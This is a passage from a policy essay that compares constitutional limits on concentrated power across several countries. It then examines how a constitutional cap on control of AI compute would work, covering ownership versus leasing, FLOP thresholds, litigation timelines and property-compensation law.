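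The Senate referred SF 4114 to its judiciary and public safety committee, and Bomboy reported no further action by mid-April. The proposal would have had to pass both houses before the session ended in May to reach the November ballot. Even if the amendment were adopted, Congress could override it, because a valid federal statute prevails over a state constitution as well as over state laws. In March 2026, the White House urged Congress to override many state AI laws.

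### Taking constitutional rights from companies

Move to Amend, a campaign against corporate constitutional rights, has proposed an amendment to the federal Constitution that would reserve constitutional rights for "natural persons only". The amendment, introduced in Congress on February 12, 2025, would leave companies of every kind and other artificial entities with only the privileges that federal, state or local law gave them. The group did not write it with AI particularly in mind, but has since applied the argument to AI in a statement on AI personhood (Move to Amend, 2026). It expects companies to keep using their own rights to resist regulation, for example by claiming that rules on a model's output restrict their speech or that demands for information about training are unconstitutional searches.

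This part of the amendment would work without a further law. If an AI company claimed that a limit on its data centers violated its constitutional rights, the judge could reject the claim after confirming only that the company was a corporation. A legislature would still have to pass the limit itself. The amendment would make such a statute easier to defend, but it would also make it harder for a company to resist a government takeover of its models. As written, it would end the company's right under the Constitution to compensation for seized property. Universities, charities and unions would lose the same protection. This is a serious drawback for anyone who worries about government as well as corporate control of AI.

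A second section requires governments to "regulate, limit, or prohibit" political contributions and spending, so that money doesn't give anyone substantially more influence over an election. This is closer to a limit on concentrated power than anything else in the American proposals, though it concerns money in elections. It has the same weakness as the Philippine dynasty clause because it orders legislatures to act without defining "substantially more" influence or saying what happens if they fail to act. The amendment also needs approval from two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so it is very unlikely to pass soon.

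### A right to compute

Some campaigners want to limit governments' power over compute. In New Hampshire, legislators led by Representative Keith Ammon have proposed adding a right to compute to the state constitution. An amendment there needs approval from three-fifths of each house and then two-thirds of the voters. If adopted, it would bind only the state and its local governments.

The *Petition for Congress and all State Legislatures*, a small online campaign, seeks to extend the idea to the whole country. Its text would protect the people's right to "acquire, keep, access, use, and employ computation resources" and ends, like the Second Amendment, with "shall not be infringed". The petition compares a computer to a printing press and argues that restricting powerful AI to a small trusted group is dangerous because the group would abuse its advantage and ordinary people could not compete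 or defend themselves.

So the petitioners also see themselves as opponents of concentrated control, and they have a point about some kinds of regulation, since a license that only a few companies could afford would protect those companies from competitors. But the text gives the same protection to someone with one graphics card as to someone with a million. Courts could enforce this right immediately, and if they let companies invoke it, as they do with free speech, the owner of the country's largest data centers could use it to challenge any limit on their size.

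How strictly they would do so depends on their wording. Montana's right to compute, passed as an ordinary statute in 2025, allows the government to restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A limit on concentration might pass that test if the state could show a specific danger, but a general worry about one company's power probably would not be enough. Montana's legislature can amend or repeal its statute, but a constitutional right without exceptions would be much harder to change if it turned out to protect the wrong people.

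If the United States adopted both the right to compute and the Move to Amend proposal, only individuals, not corporations, would hold the right. Congress could then cap a company's data centers, but a billionaire who personally owned the same machines could still invoke the right.

### The missing cap

| Text | Status | Type | What a court could do with it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile, Article 19(1) | In force since 2021 | Right, with an order to legislate | Help someone protect their own brain data |
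| Greece, proposed Article 5B | Needs 180 votes in the next Parliament | Statement of purpose | Interpret other laws, perhaps void a government use of AI |
| Minnesota, SF 4114 | Proposed in 2026 | Removal of rights | Reject a free-speech claim under the state constitution |
| Move to Amend, Section 1 | Introduced in Congress in 2025 | Removal of rights | Reject a company's constitutional claims |
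| Right to compute | Proposed in New Hampshire and by petition | Right | Strike down limits on compute |

None of these texts caps anyone's control over compute or models, and no national constitution appears to contain such a cap. The right to compute would work against a cap. The provisions that remove rights would eliminate possible legal defenses against a cap that a legislature had already passed.

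The numerical thresholds that do exist are in ordinary regulation. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, set thresholds of 10^26 FLOP for training a model and 10^23 for one trained mainly on biological sequences. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25. The petition objects to both, and to regulators' power to change such figures without a vote of the legislature. These thresholds trigger obligations, although the petition calls them compute limits. A company that crossed the American threshold had to report to the government, and one that crosses the European threshold has to notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the model's risks. Neither rule was a cap on how much compute a company can use to train a model or how many data centers it can own.

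## What separated the limits that worked from those that did not

The table compares 14 provisions from eight countries. It leaves out Chile's brain-data clause and the proposals on AI because none of them limits how much one owner can control. It includes Kenya's gender rule, which isn't about concentrated control either, because Kenya applied one quota in two ways. The last column shows whether anyone's control of an office, a company or a market changed, which is harder to achieve than a favorable ruling.

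| Provision | Complete in the text? | Whom it binds | Do those who must define it gain from delay? | Who could start a case | Could an existing body carry out the remedy? | Time taken | Did control change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Section 3 | Class clear, procedure missing | Officeholders | Depends on who is barred | Voters, under state law | Yes, until the Supreme Court ruled it out | 6 months | No |
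| Philippines, dynasties | No | The State | Yes | Citizens and parties | Yes, once a law defines a dynasty | 39 years to a court order | No |
| Philippines, youth councils | Yes, in a statute | Candidates | No | A private person | Yes | 2½ years | Yes, one candidacy |
| Philippines, utility ownership | Nearly ("capital" was unclear) | The State and franchise holders | Mixed | A shareholder | Yes | Almost 6 years | Mostly on paper |
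| Philippines, monopolies (fuel law) | No | Mainly the State | No | Legislators | None needed | About 2 years | Yes, newcomers gained share |
| Mexico, telephones since 2013 | Yes | Companies | No | The regulator | Yes | 9 months to first order | Partly |
| Texas, exclusive franchises | Enough to void a grant | Governments | No | A party to the contract | None needed | About 2 years | Yes, one contract |
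| Washington, private combinations | Partly | Companies and associations | Unclear | An injured competitor | Yes, a court | Up to 5 years | Yes, exclusion ended |
| Italy, television | No | Parliament | Yes | Litigants, if a judge referred the question | Yes, but the ministry didn't act | 16 years | No |
| Peru, newspapers | No | The State and owners | Unclear | Anyone | Not until 2021 | Nearly 11 years | No |
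| Brazil, interest cap | A number, but no measure of inflation | Lenders | Yes | Parties and borrowers | Probably | 15 years, then repeal | No |
| Kenya, county assemblies | Yes | Parties | No | Rarely necessary | Yes | First election | Yes |
| Kenya, National Assembly | No | Parliament | Yes | Anyone | Yes, but the president didn't act | 16 years so far | No |
| Thailand, media shares | Yes | Candidates | No law needed | Citizens and rivals | Yes | Months | Yes, but unevenly |

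A complete rule helps, but completeness doesn't explain very well which of these limits worked. The Philippine monopoly clause contains no number, yet a court struck down a fuel law under it. Washington's clause required the legislature to complete it, but a court applied it against the Seattle doctors anyway. The Brazilian cap set an exact figure and never bound a bank.

Self-interest separates the cases better. In four of them, the people who had to finish the rule clearly stood to lose from it or preferred to wait: Philippine dynasties, Italian television, the Brazilian cap and Kenya's National Assembly. Control didn't change in any of the four. But anyone judging self-interest in these cases already knows how each one ended, so hindsight may make it seem to explain more than it does. It also doesn't explain Peru, where the legislature mostly stayed out of the dispute and the plaintiffs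 lost in court.

The remedies that worked were modest. Courts voided a contract or a statute, took one name off a ballot, or told a medical society to stop excluding its rivals. No judge in the 14 cases used a constitutional clause to make an owner give up an established business. The two Peruvian rulings against El Comercio's purchase came closest, but neither survived. Mexico's regulator probably did more to an incumbent than any of the courts did, but it made América Móvil share its network rather than break up.

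### Cases that break the pattern

An exact number was not enough to make the Brazilian cap work. Like the Philippine ownership rule, the cap set an exact percentage but left a key term undefined. The Philippine court supplied a definition, but the Brazilian court refused to. One likely reason is that the Philippine ruling threatened a few companies, while the Brazilian cap would have hit every lender in the country. More detail doesn't reliably prevent such gaps. *Constitutional Specificity, Unwritten Understandings and Constitutional Agreement* finds that constitutions are getting longer and more detailed, but that the longer constitutions of common-law countries aren't necessarily clearer.

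In Italy, by contrast, the Constitutional Court had supplied everything the original text lacked by 2002, including a date, but no official would reassign Rete 4's frequencies. The Court had also waited 14 years. Judges often have good reasons to put off a confrontation, and Dixon and Issacharoff (2016), in *Living to Fight Another Day*, find that some of the most successful constitutional courts, including Germany's and India's, have done so. They also warn that delay sometimes only postpones an inevitable conflict. In Italy, delay made the conflict worse, because Rete 4's owner became prime minister in the meantime.

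Kenya offers the cleanest comparison, since the country, the courts and the quota were the same. The county assemblies met the quota from their first election, under a constitution that specified how to fill their extra seats. The quota is still unmet in the National Assembly, where the constitution left the method to Parliament. However, the complete wording for the county assemblies may itself be partly a sign that nobody powerful opposed it. The 2010 constitution created those assemblies, so they had no sitting members to object, while the National Assembly had many. The youth-council rule has the same weakness as evidence, because Congress was restricting candidates for local youth councils, not its own members.

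The comparison also has too few cases to separate five possible causes, which allow 32 combinations even if each is a simple yes or no. There are only 14 cases, all prominent ones that people fought over in court or in the press, so the comparison misses quiet compliance. If a foreign investor stopped at 40 percent of a Philippine electricity company because of the constitution, no judgment records it. Supporters of the 2022 law complained that the ownership limits kept foreign capital out, so the limits probably deterred some investors, but nobody has a count of the investments that didn't happen. Nobody has counted the politicians who kept a son off the ballot because of such a clause either, or the publishers who never made an offer for a rival. The table may therefore understate what these clauses achieved.

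### Why drafters leave a rule to a later law

*Deciding not to decide* (Ginsburg and Dixon, 2011) sets out the main theory of why drafters write incomplete constitutional texts. Decision costs are the time and bargaining needed to reach agreement. Error costs arise when drafters fix a rule that later turns out to be wrong. Leaving the rule to a later law lowers both. The drafters need to agree only that a subject belongs in the constitution, and a later legislature will know more and can correct its mistakes by an ordinary majority.

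Constitutional drafters often leave issues to ordinary law. Ginsburg and Dixon checked 981 national constitutions, going back to 1789, on 120 issues, and found that 59 percent explicitly left at least one issue to ordinary law. Those that did left almost four on average. The practice has become more common, rising from a mean of 1.6 issues in constitutions adopted before 1919 to 3.5 in those adopted after World War II. The usual subjects are citizenship and the qualifications and pay of legislators. No limit on private economic power is among the 20 issues most often left to ordinary law.

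The theory works well when later legislators want to settle the question and new information helps them do it. South Africa's 1996 constitution left land redistribution largely to legislation, so governments could move from grants for poor individual landholders toward supporting larger groups and black commercial farmers as evidence came in, although many supporters of land reform criticized the change. A fixed rule would have been much harder to adjust.

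A later legislature may know more than the drafters did, but it may also want something different. Drafters usually can't supervise the people they delegate to, as Ginsburg and Dixon acknowledge, and some deferred laws never take effect. Afghanistan's 1964 constitution allowed political parties, but the law they depended on never took effect. This left the legislature gridlocked and helped lead to a coup nine years after the constitution was adopted. By one count, Brazil's 1988 constitution needed 314 new laws, and no party has won a majority in its Congress since.

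Ginsburg and Dixon mostly blame inertia and overload. That explanation fits Brazil's missing strike law better than the Philippine dynasty clause, since members of the Philippine Congress filed anti-dynasty bills for decades but had career reasons not to pass them. A deadline can push an overloaded legislature to act, but a legislature that dislikes the rule may miss it, as Kenya's did, or pass a weak law, as the Philippine Congress may.

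Hamoudi (2020) offers a less charitable theory, arguing that drafters in Iraq and India handled disputes over personal law, which covers matters such as marriage and inheritance, by making promises they never intended to keep. He borrows the term "promissory fraud" from American tort law and notes that nobody can sue a constitution's drafters for it. Ginsburg and Dixon consider a related idea, that drafters are lazy or want credit for the document without making the hard choices. They reject it as a general account because most drafters seem to care about their country's long-term direction. One assembly can include both kinds of drafter. Nolledo plainly wanted a ban on dynasties, but some of the commissioners who voted with him may have been content with a clause that would do nothing, and the 39 years of inaction that followed would have suited them.

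Ginsburg and Dixon's most useful suggestion is an interim rule, written into the constitution, that applies until the legislature replaces it. Australia's drafters did this for federal elections. Parliament took one year to pass a law on who could vote and 17 years to pass one on electoral procedure, and the delay had no practical consequence. An interim rule can also change who benefits from delay. If the 1987 Philippine constitution had barred relatives within the second degree until Congress provided otherwise, the dynasties would have been the ones pressing for a statute. The drafters would have had to agree on that default, which brings back some of the bargaining they wanted to avoid. Agreeing on an interim rule should still be easier than agreeing on a permanent one, because the losing side can hope to change it by ordinary law, although that side could also use such a law to weaken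 it severely.

Leaving issues to ordinary law may help a constitution last, but that doesn't show that the deferred limits work. In Ginsburg and Dixon's statistical model, each additional issue left to ordinary law is associated with about a 5 percent lower risk that a country will replace its constitution, though they suspect that very heavy deferral raises the risk. A constitution can last while one of its clauses does nothing, as the Philippine one has.

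### How a text can coordinate people without a court

Citizens, as well as courts, can make a constitutional limit effective. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats policing rulers as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler can usually defeat one group that resists, but not all groups together. Each group therefore needs to know what the others regard as a violation, and it can learn this from a constitutional text.

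*The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (Weingast 2005) gives the simplest version, with one ruler and two citizens. Suppose the ruler takes 3 units of wealth from the first citizen, and resisting costs each citizen 1. If both resist, the ruler falls and the victim recovers the 3. If only one resists, the ruler stays in power and the resister loses 1. Joint resistance therefore leaves the victim 2 better off but the bystander 1 worse off, unless it also protects the bystander from a later attack. If the bystander would otherwise lose 3 with probability *p*, and helping now would prevent that, helping is worthwhile only if 3*p* is greater than 1, so *p* must exceed one third. Even then, each citizen has to expect the other to resist.

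Leeson and Suarez (2016), in *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta*, draw from this literature three conditions that limits on a ruler must meet to last. The limits must be public and clear enough that people agree on when the ruler has broken them. Both the ruler and the citizens who made the bargain must be better off keeping it. And the limits must serve every group whose help a successful rebellion would need. They argue that the charter of 1215, which King John disregarded within 90 days, failed these conditions, and that the reissued charter, in its final form of 1225, met them and lasted. One difference is that the 1215 text let a committee of 25 barons seize the king's castles if he broke its terms, a provision that later versions dropped. Their theory predicts that a ruler will prefer to fight if a bargain leaves him with too little. This is a plausible reading of one case, though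 it is easier to see which conditions a document met after learning whether it survived.

The Philippine dynasty clause does badly on all three conditions. Voters can honestly disagree about whether the constitution forbids a governor's daughter from serving as mayor. Most House members would lose from a strict rule, and many voters in their districts depend on the families it would restrict. The same constitution's limit of one six-year term for the president is different because a violation is easy to recognize. When allies of President Fidel Ramos tried to lift that limit in 1997, Corazon Aquino and Cardinal Jaime Sin led a huge rally against them in Manila, and Ramos left office on schedule. The Supreme Court had already blocked one of the attempts that March, so the rally was not the only reason the limit held.

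The theory was developed for rulers and needs some adjustment for companies. Leeson and Suarez point out that private people usually keep their bargains because either side can stop dealing with the other, while most subjects can't leave their king. Customers of a dominant company are in between. They can enforce a norm by switching if a good alternative exists, but where control is most concentrated there may be none. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue more generally that ordinary people can punish violations by withdrawing cooperation or damaging reputations, but only if some institution states the rules and the rules are clear, open, stable and universal. A limit on "excessive control" of a market meets the conditions of clarity and stability poorly, because the term is vague and the threshold has to change every few years.

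Levinson (2011) points out that many theories explain how an institution constrains the powerful but not why the powerful don't abolish it. Mexico abolished its telecommunications regulator after 11 years. Levinson gives several reasons why some arrangements last anyway. Parties that expect to alternate in power may both want an independent referee. People who have invested in working with an institution don't want to start again. A policy can also strengthen its supporters or weaken its opponents, as when airline deregulation in the United States made the industry less cohesive and so less able to bring back the old cartel.

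In Mexico the first of these reasons was weak, because a coalition large enough to amend the constitution had little need to plan for losing. The regulator mostly benefited telephone customers, who each saved a little and were not organized. Just as enforcing a limit weakens its opponents, each year without enforcement leaves the people it would restrict with more money and more offices to use against it, as happened in Italian television and the Philippine provinces.

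### Evidence from many countries

The largest studies of whether constitutional promises matter are about rights. In *Sham Constitutions* (2013), David Law and Mila Versteeg compared what constitutions promise with what governments do on more than a dozen rights over about three decades. Among constitutions that deliver little, they call those that promise much shams and those that promise little weak. I-CONnect's *Constitutional Text and Political Reality in China* reports that China was among the 25 worst shams in 1986 but had moved to the list of the 25 weakest by 2006.

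Law and Versteeg's score measures the gap between what a constitution promises and what the government does, so a country can improve its score by promising less. If the score covered interest rates, Brazil's would have improved in 2003, when it repealed a cap it had never applied. A country with no limit on concentrated control would score perfectly on that subject. The score also doesn't show whether the constitution caused the compliance, because a government that respects free speech might have done so without the clause.

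In *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), Adam Chilton and Versteeg tried to isolate the effect of constitutional text, using data on more than 180 countries, survey experiments and case studies. They found that rights people exercise through organizations, such as the rights to form unions and political parties and to practice a religion, are associated with better government practice. Rights that people mostly exercise alone, such as free speech and freedom from torture, showed no comparable effect. Their explanation is that a union or a church has members, money and a reason to fight for its own existence, while a torture victim usually has no standing organization behind them. They describe even organized rights as speed bumps, which slow a determined government without stopping it. They also found that constitutional rights to education and health care didn't raise spending on either.

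Their explanation fits several of the cases here. Unions, farm groups and cooperatives backed Group Health. Brazilian unions won a usable right to strike, while Brazilian borrowers sued one at a time and lost. But organization isn't enough, since parties and campaign groups have backed the Philippine petitions and no dynasty has yet lost an office. A limit on concentrated control also faces a problem that a right to unionize doesn't, because the best-organized party is often the one the limit is meant to restrict. This was true of the King County doctors and of El Comercio, which campaigned on readers' right to choose.

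These studies are only indirect evidence about limits on concentration. They measure how governments treat people, but the outcome that matters here is who holds offices, shares or machines. They also mostly count a constitution's promises without checking whether a threshold or an agency backs them. A direct test would compare concentration before and after countries adopted clauses limiting it, and would include similar countries without such clauses. Mexico's telephone data come closest, but they cover only one industry in one country.

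## Applying such a provision to AI computing power

Suppose a country adopts a constitutional clause that bars anyone from controlling more than 25 percent of its AI compute. Like the Philippine ownership rule and the Brazilian interest cap, the clause sets an exact number but leaves a key term undefined, in this case "controlling". That term would be harder to apply to compute than to newspapers, because the companies that own most AI chips are often not the ones that train leading models on them.

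### Who owns AI compute and who uses it

The research group Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google has the most, with around 25 percent of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* Whether a worldwide version of the clause would cover Google therefore depends on the estimate's margin of error.

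The results differ when chips are counted by who uses them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates chip use by five leading developers in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same amount of arithmetic per second. The last column below gives each estimate as a share of the world total of 17.1 million in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

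| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 9% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

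By this measure no developer comes near 25 percent, and all five together use a little over a third. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* reaches the same conclusion. Much of the remaining computing power is used to choose advertisements, run search features or serve other cloud customers. The figures are a year old. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

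Compute is even more concentrated by country. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

Chip supply is the most concentrated part of the industry. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), Nvidia designed the chips that provide over 66 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all leading AI chips, whoever designed them. Three companies make most of the specialized memory, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest features. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main alternative, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The 25 percent clause would probably miss all of these suppliers, because they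 mostly sell chips or equipment and don't run the data centers. A clause aimed at them would have to limit shares of production, and few countries host any of that production.

### Renting and directing

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the computing power they use. OpenAI's main suppliers are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic started with Amazon and Google, and in 2026 it added CoreWeave and SpaceX, whose own AI division competes with Anthropic.

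The renter controls the computing power in only some of these arrangements. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes an Indiana campus where Amazon had installed about 470,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, apparently for Anthropic's sole or main use. Amazon owns the chips, but Anthropic presumably decides what most of them do from day to day. By contrast, Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run Anthropic's models on their own clouds and sell access to customers. Anthropic pays for this compute but may be unable to move it to research. Including or excluding such third-party compute can change the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by 10 to 25 percent.

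A long commitment to rent computing power also makes a renter more like an owner. *Anthropic's IPO takes outside money and keeps the vote* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing shows $265.6 billion in fixed computing payments. According to the same filing, a single share gives the company's seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the ordinary shareholder vote. A court deciding who ultimately controls the computing power might therefore settle on Amazon, Anthropic or the seven co-founders.

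The U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses chip exports, has faced this problem. In guidance for an earlier rule, BIS noted that different parties may own a data center, guard it, own the chips, secure the network and use the compute. It told whoever owned the chips to apply for the authorization, but deciding who must apply is much easier than deciding who has too much power.

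Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented compute to the cloud company and does not use a strict legal definition of ownership. It also notes that developers or outside investors jointly own some of the data centers it assigns to a single technology company. This approach is sensible for tracking an industry, but a court that ordered a sale would have to know exactly who held title.

### The clause in a country with five companies

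In a hypothetical country with 100 units of AI compute, Company A owns 40 units, B owns 30, C owns 20 and D owns 10. A laboratory, L, owns none but leases 25 units from A and 10 from B.

| Company | Owns | Uses | Owns or uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **40** | 15 | **40** |
| B | **30** | 20 | **30** |
| C | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| L | 0 | **35** | **35** |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 135 |

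The bold figures are over the limit. If control means ownership, A and B break the rule. If it means use, only L does. If either is enough, all three break it, and the total comes to 135 because each leased unit counts twice.

Because the word "controlling" is ambiguous here, a judge would look first to the purpose of the clause. If the drafters feared that an owner could cut off everyone who depends on its machines, ownership is the better test, since A can refuse to renew L's lease. If they feared that one organization would build a model far beyond anyone else's, use is the better test, since only L can use 35 units for a single training run. Drafters who worried about both would probably want the test in the third column, but they would need to have stated it.

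The judge would then have to read the leases. A ten-year lease of a dedicated building gives L much more control than a contract that lets A reclaim the machines at a month's notice or move L to slower ones. If the contract lets A decide what L may train, A arguably directs all 40 of its units even though L runs 25 of them.

Links between the companies also matter. If A could appoint most of L's directors, a court might treat them as one group with 50 units, A's own 40 plus the 10 that L leases from B. Amazon and Google both hold stakes in Anthropic and rent chips to it, but neither controls it, so a judge would have to decide how large a stake is enough to treat two companies as one group.

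Even the unit of measurement can change who is breaking the law. Suppose C's chips are newer and do twice as much work as the others when running finished models, but are no faster at arithmetic by the usual measure. Measured by that work, C has 40 units out of 120, or 33 percent, and is over the limit. B has 30 out of 120, or exactly 25 percent, so it now complies. This assumption is plausible, since Li (2026) found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while the standard measure of compute grew 2.6-fold.

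With four owners, all can stay within 25 percent only if each owns exactly 25 units. Any judge who ordered a sale would therefore want a fifth owner, and the obvious buyer is L. If L bought the 25 units it leases from A, and B sold 5 to D, everyone would comply with an ownership rule. L would still use 35 units but would now own 25 of them, so enforcing the clause as a limit on ownership would have strengthened the company that the other reading restricts.

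A could also sell 25 units to a friendly investment fund and lease them back. Its ownership would fall to 15 units, but its use of compute and its dealings with L would stay the same. The Philippine Supreme Court tried to look past formal ownership by defining capital as voting shares, but PLDT still found a friendly fund to hold voting shares.

In a country that is just starting to build data centers, the clause would be unworkable. The first company to open one would own 100 percent of the country's compute, and the country would need at least four owners to comply. Drafters could fix this by exempting small amounts of compute, but they would then have to add a second number to the clause, in a unit that will soon be out of date.

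Drafters can write a percentage that avoids some of these problems. A US chip rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 allows certain exports to China and Macau only if total shipments of the product there are no more than 50 percent of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. An official can check this from sales records. Such a rule is easier to write for sales of one product than for control of a whole country's machines.

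### Thresholds measured in FLOP

Existing AI laws set thresholds for models rather than for their owners, so they do not address control. They impose duties on a developer once the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model exceeds a set amount.

| Law | Threshold | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the member states' Council objects |
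| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | The legislature |

The EU's threshold is the most flexible. Article 51 of the act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, for example because algorithms or hardware have improved. Exceeding the threshold also creates only a presumption, so a company may argue that its model is less capable than the computing total suggests. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold.

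California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to publish safety information and report serious incidents. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, but it can't change them itself. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to follow California's law closely. The act takes effect in 2027 and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, but the statute itself sets the 10^26 threshold.

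A fixed compute threshold becomes a worse measure of capability as developers learn to do more with the same amount of compute. *Compute & Hardware* cites an older Epoch AI estimate that the efficiency of language-model training doubles every 8 months. If that held for three years, efficiency would double 4.5 times, and a model that once took 10^26 FLOP to train could be matched with about 4.4 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold. The estimate ranges from 5 to 14 months per doubling, so the compute needed could fall by a factor of between 6 and about 150 over the three years.

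A fixed number also comes to cover too much, because as compute gets cheaper, more developers exceed it with models that no longer lead the field. The same page reports more than 30 models at the 10^25 scale by the middle of 2025. If a constitution had fixed that figure two years earlier to cover a few exceptional systems, it would by then have covered dozens of ordinary ones, and correcting it would have required an amendment.

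A FLOP threshold would be a poor limit on concentration even if someone kept it up to date. A company that owned 60 percent of a country's compute could train many models that each stayed below the threshold, while a small company could exceed it with a single model trained on rented chips. The useful part of these laws for drafters to copy is the EU provision that lets a regulator revise the threshold.

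### A three-year lawsuit

Ownership cases are slow. Peru's newspaper case took nearly 11 years, and three years would be fast for a first case about control of AI compute. In the US government's lawsuit over Google's search monopoly, the court took almost four years to rule that Google had broken the law and another 13 months to decide on a remedy. By then, generative AI had changed the market so much that the judge cited it as one reason for caution, and he refused to order the sale of the Chrome browser.

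AI systems would change a great deal during a three-year lawsuit. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes in half its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that trend held, it would double ten times in three years, a 1,024-fold increase. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, which would grow to about 14 years of full-time work.

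This projection assumes that a recent trend will continue, and it may not. The 3.6-month doubling time is also shorter than METR's earlier estimates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a doubling time of about 196 days over the whole period it covered and 131 days since 2023. At those rates, the time horizon would double between five and a half and eight and a half times during the same lawsuit, growing roughly 50-fold at the slower rate or 330-fold at the faster one. Even at the slowest of the three rates, the judge would be ruling on a very different technology from the one in the complaint.

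A percentage cap handles growth in computing power better than a FLOP threshold does, because 25 percent of the total is still 25 percent when the total grows. But shares can change quickly. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. More recently, the capacity that companies add each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If a case took three years and the total grew at one of those rates, all the chips in use when the case was filed would make up only 3 to 6 percent of the compute in use when it was decided.

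In the invented country, A could comply without selling anything. If A added no units, its 40 would fall to exactly 25 percent of the total once the other owners had doubled their combined holdings from 60 to 120, which would take about seven months at the faster rate. A would otherwise keep growing, but it could promise not to, and a judge might reasonably accept that promise instead of ordering a sale.

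The chips also become outdated. Epoch AI found that the median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. An order to sell the machines named in a three-year-old complaint would mostly transfer hardware that was about to fall out of use in frontier training. To be of any use, the order would also have to limit A's future purchases.

### Compute abroad and federal law

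The phrase "a country's AI compute" could mean the machines on its territory or the machines its companies own, and the two can differ widely. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, map 137 kinds of activity in the AI supply chain, from raw materials to finished models. They link Swiss companies to nine of these activities, but only one takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies are linked to one, while four take place in Vietnam. They caution that neither hosting an activity nor being home to the companies involved gives a government control by itself.

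If the clause covers machines on the country's territory, a company can stay under the limit by building its next data center abroad and using it over the network. If it covers what national companies own anywhere, it misses foreign companies, which may own most of the country's data centers. A court can give orders to any company that does business in the country, even about assets abroad, but it has little power over one that can serve customers from elsewhere. The United States could come closest to enforcing such a clause because so much of the world's compute is located there.

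An American state would find it harder to apply such a provision, since a company could build in the next state. In 2023 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs although most of its costs fell on farmers in other states, so a state law isn't automatically invalid because it affects other states. But a state could not favor local companies over outside ones.

A federal statute would override a state's cap, as it would Minnesota's proposed amendment. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, which is why the White House turned to Congress in March 2026. At that point no general federal ban on state AI laws existed, and SB 53 was in force. A company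 could still argue that a state cap on compute conflicted with a particular federal law or with national security policy. It would have a better argument against a cap on data centers than against a duty to publish a safety plan.

### Property and compensation

An order to sell machines raises the question of who pays for the loss. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the US government takes private property for public use, and the Fourteenth extends this requirement to the states. American courts have broken up companies under antitrust law since the Standard Oil case of 1911 without treating the breakups as takings, since the owner keeps the proceeds of the sale. But those companies had broken the law through their conduct, while the 25 percent clause could force a sale on a company that had only built faster than its competitors.

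A rule that limits the use of property without taking it usually faces a looser test, which the Supreme Court set out in *Penn Central* (1978). Judges consider how much the owner lost, what it could reasonably have expected when it invested, and what kind of interference the rule involves. A ban on buying more chips would probably survive. An order to sell existing chips within six months is riskier, because the only permitted buyers would be companies still under the cap, and they would know that the seller had no choice. The risk is greater if the clause came after the investment.

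A rule based on use would disrupt contracts instead. If a court ordered L to give up 10 of its 35 units, somebody would have to decide whether L still owed rent on them. If L's commitments were as large as Anthropic's, that dispute could be larger than the original case.

Other countries have more freedom here. A new clause in a national constitution ranks equally with the older property clause, so judges would have to reconcile the two and could treat the cap as a legitimate limit on property. Foreign owners might still seek compensation from an arbitration panel under an investment treaty. In the United States, a clause in a state constitution ranks below the federal constitution, including its property protections. If the state also had a constitutional right to compute, the owner could invoke that too.

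### Evidence

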